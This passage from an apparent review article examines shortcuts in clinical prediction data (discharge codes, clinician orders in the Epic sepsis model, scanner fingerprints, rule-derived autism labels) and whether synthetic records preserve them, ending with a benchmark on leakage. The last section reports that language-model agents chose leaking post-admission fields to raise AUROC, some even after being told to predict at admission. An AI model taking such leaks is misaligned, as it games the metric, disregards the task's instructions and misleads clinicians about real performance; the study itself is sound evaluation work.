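Comparing pairs of columns would reveal the lost link between culture orders and sepsis, but it can miss the loss of a shortcut that involves three columns. Suppose a hospital routinely runs blood panel A in the morning and panel B at night, and staff order A at night or B in the morning only when a patient worries them. A generator could reproduce the table for every pair of columns exactly and still miss the relation among all three.

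| Panel and time | Patients in each dataset | Sepsis, real records | Sepsis, synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, morning (routine) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 400 (10%) |
| A, night | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 100 (10%) |
| B, morning | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 100 (10%) |
| B, night (routine) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 400 (10%) |

In both the real and synthetic datasets, 10% of patients have sepsis for every panel and every time of day. The synthetic records therefore score perfectly when any two columns are compared with the real ones. Yet a model that only checks whether a panel is off schedule can detect sepsis with an AUROC of 0.86 in the real records, but scores 0.5 in the synthetic ones. The kidney models that D'Amour and colleagues tested had access to similar clues in the timing and choice of blood tests.

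### Relations that generators lose or invent

Kuo and colleagues tested how well generators preserve relations between variables. They distinguish three kinds of validity, for descriptive, predictive and causal questions in epidemiology. Synthetic data have descriptive fidelity if they reproduce how common each characteristic is, including within subgroups. They have clinical utility if they can be used to predict risk accurately. Causal questions require structural validity, which means that the variables depend on one another as they do in the original data.

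Kuo and colleagues' original dataset, PRIME-CVD, describes 50,000 adults without earlier cardiovascular disease, about 4% of whom have a cardiovascular event within five years. They call it the real data in their comparisons, but it is a rule-based simulation. Its makers specified by hand which variables affect which others and took the numbers from Australian health statistics, so the true relations between the variables are known.

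Kuo and colleagues fitted four generators to it. The first was a generative adversarial network called WGAN-GP. The second added a variational autoencoder, which feeds the network compressed versions of the original records instead of random noise. The third, a diffusion model, started from noise and removed it step by step to produce a record. The fourth, a masked model, repeatedly hid parts of an existing record and filled them in.

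All four generators reproduced the overall distributions, although the diffusion and masked models bunched some values, such as blood pressure, too closely together. All four did worse within the five groups that Kuo and colleagues formed by neighbourhood disadvantage. The researchers then used each synthetic dataset to estimate hazard ratios, the factors by which characteristics such as smoking multiply the rate of cardiovascular events. Three generators gave ratios broadly in line with those from the original data, but the diffusion model exaggerated several.

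Calibration was harder to preserve. When a model is well calibrated, its predicted risks match the observed frequencies and its calibration slope is 1. Kuo and colleagues measured error as the slope's distance from 1. Over the whole cohort, a model trained on WGAN-GP's synthetic records had an error of 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 of a model trained on the original records. Within the five groups, its errors were between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original records. A developer who checked only the whole cohort would have judged the synthetic records as good as the original ones.

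To assess structural validity, the researchers ran an algorithm that infers a graph of dependencies from data, then compared each synthetic dataset's graph with the original's. The graph results below are medians over 20 runs.

| Source of records | Calibration error across the five groups | Original links that reappeared | Synthetic links that were in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | 0.04–0.08 | – | – |
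| WGAN-GP | 0.15–0.35 | 83% | 41% |
| WGAN-GP with autoencoder | 0.58–0.99 | 58% | 30% |
| Diffusion model | 0.22–0.80 | 79% | 29% |
| Masked model | 0.04–0.45 | 92% | 46% |

With every generator, more than half of the links in the synthetic graph were absent from the original. Most links are not shortcuts, but a feature must be linked to the outcome to serve as a shortcut, so a generator can hide shortcuts by dropping links or create them by inventing links.

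The percentages are rough because the study has only one original dataset and the algorithm that infers the graphs itself makes mistakes. PRIME-CVD also has no copied notes or billing codes, so the results cannot show how well generators preserve them. But the results do show that current generators distort relations even in a tidy table, which should be easier to reproduce than hospital records.

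### When synthetic data are suitable

Kulynych and colleagues ask when synthetic data can replace or supplement real data. For data sharing, they say this depends on whether anyone knows in advance how the recipient will use the data. If the purpose is narrow, developers can design the generator to preserve the relevant statistics. The US Census Bureau did this for the 2020 census by adding noise to protect privacy while keeping chosen population counts accurate. If the purpose is broad, the recipient usually cannot tell whether a pattern in the synthetic data also exists in the real data.

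Better generators cannot produce synthetic records that guarantee accurate answers to every question about the real data and still protect patients' privacy. An attacker who gets accurate answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct its records, and the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to the number of people in it.

Developers also add synthetic records to a training set that is too small. Kulynych and colleagues argue that this can help with a new group of patients only if the generator brings in outside information about them, for example from another hospital's images. A generator fitted to the developer's own data will repeat the gaps in that data and may amplify them. Developers also need real test data from the new group to find out whether the synthetic records helped. A few hundred cases may be enough, even where training would need thousands.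 A third use of synthetic records is to make a small study's statistical estimates more precise, but nobody can check those estimates against the true values, which are unknown.

They do not analyse the testing of models on simulated data, but their argument about broad purposes seems to apply to it. Testers looking for unknown shortcuts cannot specify which relations a generator should preserve. If they knew which relations mattered, they could look for them directly in the real data.

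### What good predictions leave open

The Andalusian study is good evidence that synthetic records can replace real ones for some purposes. Ortuño and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would develop chronic kidney disease after a diabetes diagnosis, and tested them on real patients. Models trained only on synthetic histories performed about as well as models trained on real ones, and gave a stable ranking of which features mattered. Combining the two kinds of data did not improve the results, which the researchers attribute to the size of the real cohort. The generator clearly kept much of the information needed for this prediction.

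The researchers designed the task to keep the answer from leaking into the models' input. They gave the models only the history up to the diabetes diagnosis and removed patients whose kidney disease came first. Because neither model could get the answer from a later diagnosis, their agreement does not show whether the generator would have preserved such a leak.

The two models' scores can also be close for other reasons. Both models may use a shortcut that survived in the synthetic data, or the model trained on real records may use a shortcut while the one trained on synthetic data does nearly as well with legitimate information. To tell these cases apart, testers could remove the suspected shortcut from the real test records, for example by deleting discharge codes, and compare how far each model's score falls.

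A large gap in performance is just as hard to interpret. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) used 12 real health datasets and varied the columns to make 6,354 training sets of 10,000 records each. The researchers fitted seven kinds of generator to each set and trained two kinds of prediction model on the output. For California hospital discharges, the median AUROC of boosted decision trees on real patients fell from 0.810 when they were trained on real records to 0.666 when they were trained on synthetic ones. The median for a small neural network fell only from 0.854 to 0.824. Both models were trained on the same synthetic records, so a drop in score may reflect the learning method and need not mean that a shortcut has disappeared.

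That study was mainly about synthetic records that match nobody in the source population, which the researchers call hallucinations. These made up 99.1% of the median synthetic dataset. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a record counted as a hallucination unless it matched a real one in every column, after some grouping of numerical values. A table with 20 columns of ten possible values each allows 10²⁰ combinations, so even a plausible new patient would rarely match anyone.

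The rate of hallucination hardly affected predictions. For the trees, only one of the seven generators showed a significant effect, and going from no hallucinations to 100% would have lowered its models' AUROC by about 0.02. The researchers suggest that most mismatches involve columns unrelated to the outcome. They still recommend looking for impossible patients, such as women with prostate cancer, which ordinary distribution checks are not designed to find. Counting nonexistent patients does not help much in finding shortcuts, because every record can be new while the link between discharge codes and death remains intact.

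Koul and colleagues call unwarranted confidence in models trained on artificial records "synthetic trust". They argue that a thousand records generated from ten Native American patients would give a false impression of how varied that population is. They suggest measuring trustworthiness by three limits, for example no more than a 10% divergence from the real distributions, a 5% drop in sensitivity for under-represented groups and a 1% risk of re-identification. A dataset could meet all three limits and still contain the discharge-code leak.

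### Synthetic tests for small groups and for images

Real test data can also be unreliable when a group is small. If a test set includes only two patients from a group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, 2023) fit a generator to the real test set and use it to produce many synthetic patients from the small group. This adds no new information, but the generator can apply relations it learned from the other patients, and the resulting error may be smaller than the random error from testing on only two.

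They checked the method on five medical and financial datasets, using a large set of unseen real records to establish each model's true performance. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error of the estimates was 11.9 with synthetic test data and 20.3 with the scarce real data. In another experiment, they used American cancer records to predict how models would perform on British patients. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.023 with synthetic patients adjusted to match a few known British statistics, and 0.258 with the American test data itself.

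These are large improvements, and they count against a blanket rule that real test data are better. But the method relies on assumptions about how the new population differs, and van Breugel and colleagues warn that it may fail when there are only a handful of real cases. It is also less suited to finding shortcuts than to estimating average performance. If a shortcut exists only in the small group, say because one clinic codes its patients differently, a generator that applies relations learned from everyone else will tend to leave it out.

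Researchers are also developing stricter checks for synthetic images. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a method, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that combines statistics with computational topology, a way of describing the shape of complex data. Its developers compared synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is exploring synthetic data to shorten trials of imaging devices, and the statistician Yulia Gel, who helped develop the method, wants synthetic trials to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. This is a narrow purpose in Kulynych and colleagues' sense, so a check designed for it can be demanding. Passing that check would not establish that the synthetic images contain the same shortcuts as a hospital's archive,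 such as the ruler beside a skin lesion.

### Shortcuts that generators hide, keep or create

For the Andalusian records, the generator's median score for preserving correlations was 0.97 out of 1, but scores for individual pairs of variables went as low as 0. The lowest scores were for pairs of rare conditions, where the generator often reversed the sign of the correlation. A model trained on the synthetic records could learn to avoid a shortcut that would earn it reward on real ones.

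Synthetic records could get the timing of diagnoses wrong even when their other scores were good. Ortuño and colleagues generated five cohorts from the same training data. The cohort that best preserved two-way tables, with a score of 0.971, was furthest from the real pattern of diagnoses over patients' lives, at a distance of 0.641. Developers choosing by the table score would have picked that cohort, although another scored 0.970 and had a distance of only 0.251.

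Generators can also copy shortcuts from real records along with the useful relations. In the synthetic Ontario COVID-19 records that Pilgram and El Emam describe, the date of a case remained a strong predictor of death. Date probably stands in for the treatments, testing and virus variants of the time, so a model that relies on it may do poorly with later patients.

Synthetic records sometimes exaggerate patterns in the real ones. Ortuño and colleagues trained models to predict a patient's sex from the diagnoses. Models trained on synthetic records and tested on real ones reached an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for models trained on real records and tested on synthetic ones. The researchers suspect that the generator had strengthened the differences between women's and men's records. The generator also produced too many women in most runs. A developer who used these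 records to test whether a model relies on sex might overestimate that reliance.

The clearest evidence that generators add features of their own comes from images. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a study by FDA researchers, examined two sets of synthetic mammograms. The sets scored 22 and 43 on a standard measure of similarity to real images, where lower scores mean greater similarity. Both scores were within the usual range of 10 to 50 for such images, but some of the images had breast outlines that do not occur in real anatomy.

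Deshpande and colleagues wrote a program that traces each outline, learns the normal range of shapes from real patients and ranks the synthetic images by how unusual they are. Three imaging scientists agreed, on average, that 66% of the most unusual images in one set and 68% in the other had artefacts, roughly 1.5 to 2 times the rates for the least unusual images. William & Mary's *Making medical images make sense* (2025) describes another statistical test that revealed systematic gaps between synthetic and real medical images, and describes a mathematical transformation that reduces those gaps.

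A diagnostic model could exploit the odd outlines if they were linked to the answer, though the FDA researchers did not test this. Suppose a developer has too few cancer images and adds synthetic ones, while all the healthy images are real. An unnatural outline then appears only in cancer cases, and a model can score well in training by detecting the generator's mistakes. No real patient has such an outline, so the shortcut would fail in use.

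A simulator's scoring can also create a shortcut. When Murphy and Saenz rewarded agents only for the final outcome, the agents often stopped after one question, or chose a middle action that suited common cases and failed in rare emergencies. The main diagnostic test had only two high-risk cases among 60, so an agent could fail both and still raise its average score.

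## Shortcuts found in real clinical records

Real clinical data contain at least four kinds of shortcut. They come from information that staff record after the event, clinicians' suspicions, the hospital or machine that produced the data, and labels calculated from the inputs. Typical synthetic records lack most of these shortcuts, though calculated labels can easily appear in them too.

### Information recorded after the event

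Hospital coders assign discharge codes for billing after reading the signed notes. Ramadan and colleagues predicted hospital death from these codes, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs so that any success would have to come from the codes. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2% of which ended in death, and tested their three models on patients who were not in the training data. The best model, a logistic regression, reached an AUROC of 0.976, outperforming published models that also used many other kinds of data from the same database.

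The codes with the most weight explain this success. In the logistic regression, a code for palliative care multiplied the odds of death by about 98, so if a patient's other codes put the risk at 2%, this one raised it to 67%. The code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds by about 220, and the code for brain death by about 113. The other two models relied heavily on a code for do-not-resuscitate status.

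One model also gave weight to a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious diagnoses, such as brain death, could easily miss this shortcut.

Some of the models' accuracy is probably legitimate, because doctors know about burns, broken limbs and chronic conditions soon after admission. Ramadan and colleagues did not fit a comparison model with only those codes, so it is unclear how much of the 0.976 comes from the leak.

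Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of the 92 that predicted something about the same admission their data came from, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. They did not measure how much the codes inflated each result. They suspect that the problem is at least as common with private hospital data, which outsiders can rarely check, but they have no direct evidence.

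American codes carry a "present on admission" flag, but it doesn't remove the leak. Coders assign the flag after the codes, so it records when an illness began, not when anyone knew about it. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time at which the records system stored each item.

Developers can also create a leak when they cut records into training examples. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common case, in which patients who develop sepsis contribute data only from admission to onset, while the others contribute their whole stay. The time since admission then helps reveal which patients develop sepsis, as do events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

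An invented case usually stops at the moment of decision, so it contains nothing that staff recorded later. A generator fitted to real records can copy the leak from those later entries. But it might lose the link between death and a rare code such as brain death, since the generator in the Andalusian diabetes study handled pairs of rare conditions badly.

### The clinician's own suspicion

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, begins with vague symptoms. Staff who suspect it order tests and often start treatment before the patient meets any formal definition. These orders, unlike discharge codes, are available at prediction time, but a model that relies on them may only detect that staff already suspect sepsis.

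The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) cites a statement by the company's chief executive that its records software serves 54% of patients in the United States. The original version of the model was a logistic regression that gave each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its 50 or so inputs included medication orders, as the company's director of nursing explained in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

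*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores this version produced during 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers calculated the AUROC from the highest score in each stay before a cut-off. They compared three cut-offs: discharge, the moment the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the first sign that staff were treating possible sepsis. An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

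Suppose a patient's scores are 2, 3 and 4 until a doctor orders antibiotics, then rise to 13 and 20 before she meets the criteria, and reach 45 afterwards. Her maximum is 45 if the researchers count every score up to discharge, 20 if they stop when she meets the criteria, and 4 if they stop at the antibiotic order. If the model depends on doctors' orders, patients like her will no longer stand out once the researchers use the earliest cut-off.

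| Scores counted | Epic model, AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged by Epic model | Baseline model without orders, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | – |
| Until sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Until first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had set in, so it is a poor measure of early warning. Before any sign of treatment, the model did no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues also tested each kind of order separately. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while counting only those from before the first order for fluids lowered it to 0.61. This pattern fits a model whose scores depend on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

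An earlier cut-off also removes ordinary information. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Using each patient's maximum score may also have made patients with sepsis appear to be at lower risk, since a patient whose scores stop after a few hours has fewer chances to get a high one.

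The baseline model helps to separate these effects because it used no orders. Kamran and colleagues built it from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the second and third cut-offs, mainly because earlier prediction is harder, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. By this comparison, reliance on orders accounts for only about 0.06 of the Epic model's fall. This estimate is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it suggests that the shortcut was real and had a smaller effect than the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 implies.

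An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. The spokesperson said they had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and that antibiotics had reached patients about 40 minutes sooner without any increase in their use. The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study open to serious bias in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The before-and-after study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have found milder cases. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment did not improve.

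### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order that suggested clinicians suspected it. At the University of Michigan, one of the four systems, the values were 0.82 and 0.80. The second version therefore does not share the original's failure before treatment, but more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

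Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis makes these results harder to interpret. A patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If staff missed a case entirely, the patient would count as not having sepsis, and a correct alert would count as a false alarm. The label therefore partly reflects clinicians' suspicion, even if researchers remove every trace of that suspicion from the inputs, and a model can score well partly by predicting whom doctors will treat. Staff at the four systems could also see the alerts, which may have influenced their orders, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the revised model came in.

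Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran a locally trained version of the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and applied Kamran and colleagues' method. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, stopping the evaluation at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC of 0.89. They concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The two measures may have moved in opposite directions because the cut-off changed which patients were compared. The 0.14 drop in AUROC is too large to rule out some reliance on the clinicians.

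A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its predictions are scored. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model without local tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they scored each hospital stay once, by its highest risk score, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The hourly check also found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues' AUROC fell only to 0.84 when they scored individual predictions over eight hours, perhaps because they had trained their version locally.

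A simulator can reproduce this shortcut only if its developers model staff who notice some symptoms, miss others and place orders accordingly. A fitted generator can preserve it if its developers keep both the orders and their times.

### The hospital or the machine

Patients are not spread evenly among hospitals and machines. A specialist centre sees sicker people than a local clinic and scans them on its own equipment. A model that can identify where an image came from can therefore predict the diagnosis without detecting any disease.

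Early attempts to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays are an extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks in the same way as several recent papers. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half their performance on images from Spain.

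To find out what the networks were using, the researchers swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the collections. Giving an image the style more common among COVID-19 cases raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the change was larger than for random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the collections.

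Testing at another hospital does not always reveal such shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. For instance, if COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a network that recognises men will keep part of its score at the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

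In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem among four machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves to map blood and oxygen. Each machine left its own marks on the images, from sources such as broken sensors and electrical noise. The researchers then took scans of 295 people from two of the machines and corrected the images for known faults. A neural network could still identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0, or 0.98 when given only a patch of three by three millimetres, about 1% of the image.

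Bender and colleagues next trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data, which they measured with the phi coefficient. For a two-by-two table with *a* sick and *b* healthy people on one machine, and *c* sick and *d* healthy people on the other, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

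If half the people are sick and each machine scans half of the people, φ is the difference between the two machines' disease rates. At a φ of 0.25, 62.5% of the people scanned on one machine are sick, compared with 37.5% on the other. Networks were already biased at this level. As the correlation grew stronger, they increasingly labelled people from one machine as sick and people from the other as healthy, and at the maximum correlation their answers depended only on the machine. Detecting the disease, which networks did with an AUROC of about 0.77, was much harder than identifying the machine, and this probably made them more likely to rely on the shortcut.

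Networks trained without the correlation treated both machines about equally. Their early layers still contained information about the machine, but using it no longer raised the score.

The study is limited because the researchers set the correlation themselves and the two machines were slightly different versions of the same model. But they point out that a similar correlation can arise by chance in a small dataset, or because two clinics see different patients. It may arise even with a single machine. If a clinic scans its patients first and the healthy volunteers a year later, any sensor wear in between will correlate with the diagnosis.

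Tabular data can also reveal which source a record came from. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a dataset in which most positive cases come from one source and most negative cases from another. If patients are numbered one source at a time, starting with the mostly positive source, a low patient number predicts disease.

A physics simulation of an image doesn't show the effects of a broken sensor unless somebody adds them. Generators fitted to real images are more likely to copy incidental marks, such as the side markers on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed the side markers.

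### A label calculated from the inputs

Many medical labels come from a rule. For example, a clinic gives a questionnaire, adds up the answers and records a positive result if the total passes a threshold. If a dataset contains both the answers and the result, a model can recover the rule and seem to have learned to diagnose the disease.

Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, examined two public datasets on autism screening, for which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers, whose parents answered ten questions, each scored 0 or 1. With *a*<sub>i</sub> as the score for question *i*, the label is

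$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{10} > 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule holds for all 1,054 records. The other dataset covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults, and its rule is only approximate. All 1,804 people with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. Neither label is a doctor's diagnosis of autism.

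Ben Ammar and Karamti merged the datasets and trained models on different inputs. The table gives the best AUROC for each.

| Inputs | People | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, answers and demographics | Both datasets | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographics | Both datasets | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | Both datasets | 0.766 |
| Demographics without age | Both datasets | 0.536 |
| Demographics only | Toddlers | 0.615 |
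| Demographics only | Older group | 0.733 |

Removing the total score barely helped, because a model can add up the answers itself. With demographics alone (age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism), the AUROC fell to 0.766. Even this figure is inflated, and is higher than the result for either dataset separately, because merging them created another shortcut. Age partly reveals which dataset a person came from, and about 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group. Predicting the label from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61.

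The definitions of other diseases cause the same difficulty. Doctors define and stage chronic kidney disease partly by laboratory values, and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* notes that many models use those values to predict whether a patient has the disease.

Synthetic records are more likely to contain this shortcut than any other. A simulator's author often has to use a rule to label patients as ill, and if the rule uses only columns in the model's input, the model can recover it. A fitted generator may instead blur the rule, for example by producing a few toddlers with a score of 5 and a negative label. The synthetic version would then look like a harder and more realistic problem than the original.

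### When a cue is legitimate

Some of these cues are arguably not shortcuts, because a clinician's suspicion is good evidence of illness. A nurse who orders a lactate test at two in the morning may have noticed something that the vital signs don't show, and a model that ignores the order loses information.

Whether the order is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. An early warning is meant to alert staff to sepsis they haven't noticed, and the nurse's order can't do that because she has already noticed. But if the hospital wants to predict how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow, a model that collects nurses' orders is useful, because the manager who allocates the beds doesn't know what every nurse suspects.

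| Cue | Shortcut if the model should | Why | Legitimate if the model should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for brain death | Forecast death at admission | The code does not exist yet | Summarise stays after discharge |
| Blood culture order | Warn staff of unnoticed sepsis | Staff already suspect it | Estimate demand for beds |
| Marks left by a scanner | Diagnose disease | The link with disease can break elsewhere | Identify faulty machines |
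| Answers to a questionnaire | Diagnose autism | The label only restates the answers | Score the questionnaire |

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* makes the same distinction for laboratory values that help define the disease. A model that uses these values can be useful for classifying patients automatically, but its high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early. The developer or agent who chooses the inputs therefore needs to know the model's intended use, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

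Even a legitimate cue can stop working once people use the model. If doctors trust the sepsis alerts and wait for one before ordering a culture, the model can no longer use those orders to predict sepsis. Testing the model on records from before anyone saw the alerts would not reveal this.

A model that follows clinicians' suspicions may also improve care. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, tested Epic's original model in a randomised trial in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, flagged patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital, on average, than those given usual care. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers 14,254 hospital encounters after one health system made the alerts visible. The death rate was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% that models trained on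 earlier records predicted, and antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. That study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the difference.

These results are consistent with those of Kamran and colleagues, who measured how well the model ranked patients, not what happened to them. Doctors can suspect an illness some time before they treat it. In their data, the first sign of treatment was a lactate test in 47% of cases and antibiotics in only 24%. An alert after the lactate order gives the doctor little new information about the diagnosis, but it may still get antibiotics to the patient sooner. A hospital that wants faster treatment could reasonably accept a model that uses the orders, while one that wants to find patients its staff have missed should test the model on scores from before anyone ordered anything.

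## What optimisers and AI agents do with clinical shortcuts

Simple optimisers always take a shortcut in clinical data when it raises the score. Language-model agents usually do too if nobody has told them when the prediction must be made. The most direct evidence comes from *LeakBench* (October 2026), in which Bao and colleagues asked optimisers and agents to build a model that predicts death in hospital. They left leaking fields among the available inputs and recorded which fields each one chose.

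### One planted leak and two real ones

Bao and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and two real ones.

| | Synthetic task | MIMIC-IV | Chinese hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Generated by a program | 430,731 | 1.94 million |
| Hospitals | Several, all invented | 1 | 14 |
| Patients who die | About 8% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Prediction time | Admission | 24 hours after admission | Admission |
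| Leaking fields | Later complications, procedures, length of stay | Late laboratory results, procedures, length of stay | Later diagnoses, procedures, length of stay |

The synthetic task contains a leak only because Bao and colleagues planted one. Their program fills in the three leaking columns according to whether the patient dies, so the columns partly reveal the outcome. They based the size of the leak on their earlier study of real admissions, in which AUPRC was 0.242 with the information available at admission and 0.444 with the leaking fields added. The synthetic task can therefore show what an agent does when its data contain a leak, but not whether such leaks exist in real records or how large they are.

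The real datasets already contained shortcuts, so none had to be planted. Two of the 14 Chinese hospitals reported implausibly few deaths, and Bao and colleagues excluded them under a rule set in advance. This left 12 hospitals and 1.79 million admissions. Including all 14 hospitals did not change the conclusions.

The Chinese records mark which diagnoses were present on admission, and the study treats those diagnoses as known at admission. But the marks, like the American flag, may show when an illness began rather than when anyone knew about it. If so, the models meant to be free of leakage still contain some, and the study understates the effect of leakage.

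### How the provenance check finds a leak

The check compares the prediction time with the time *t*<sub>j</sub> at which each field *j* becomes available, and assigns

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Agents can also compute new features from existing columns. The check traces each of these to its sources, which is why Bao and colleagues call it provenance-aware, and gives it the lowest value among them:

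$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_j$$

A "risk score" made from age, first blood pressure and length of stay gets an availability of min(1, 1, 0) = 0, because nobody knows the length of stay at admission. If an agent doesn't declare where a computed feature came from, the check treats the feature as unavailable. After finding a leak, the check refits the same model without the leaking fields and takes the change in the model's score as the effect of the leak.

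Bao and colleagues assigned the availability labels themselves. They know the correct labels for the synthetic task because they wrote that task, but no clinicians have independently checked the labels for the real data.

### Which fields the optimisers and agents chose

The simplest optimiser was forward selection, which adds one column at a time and uses no language model. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten versions of the synthetic task. Its models had an average AUPRC of 0.466, which fell to 0.291 without the leaks.

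When Bao and colleagues set the program to maximise AUPRC instead of AUROC, it again took every leaking column in all ten versions. It added the first leaking column at step 2.6 on average, compared with step 2.8 under AUROC. Any score that measures only how well a model ranks patients seems likely to reward the same choice.

Forward selection also selected leaking fields from both real datasets. On MIMIC-IV, leakage added 0.38 to AUPRC but only 0.07 to AUROC, and it made the model look more useful to doctors than it was. Bao and colleagues measured usefulness by net benefit, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones, with each false alarm counting for less the more of them doctors would accept per correct one. If doctors would accept 19, the leaking model appeared as useful as one that gave 138 correct alarms and no false ones per 10,000 patients. Without the leak, the figure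 was 85.

The language-model agents could run Python code to inspect the data before committing to inputs and a modelling method. In one condition, Bao and colleagues told the agents to maximise AUROC and did not mention a prediction time. In the other, they also told the agents to predict at admission and use no later information. The table shows how many runs on the synthetic task used at least one leaking field.

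| Model | Month (2026) | No prediction time given | Instructed to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6-astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

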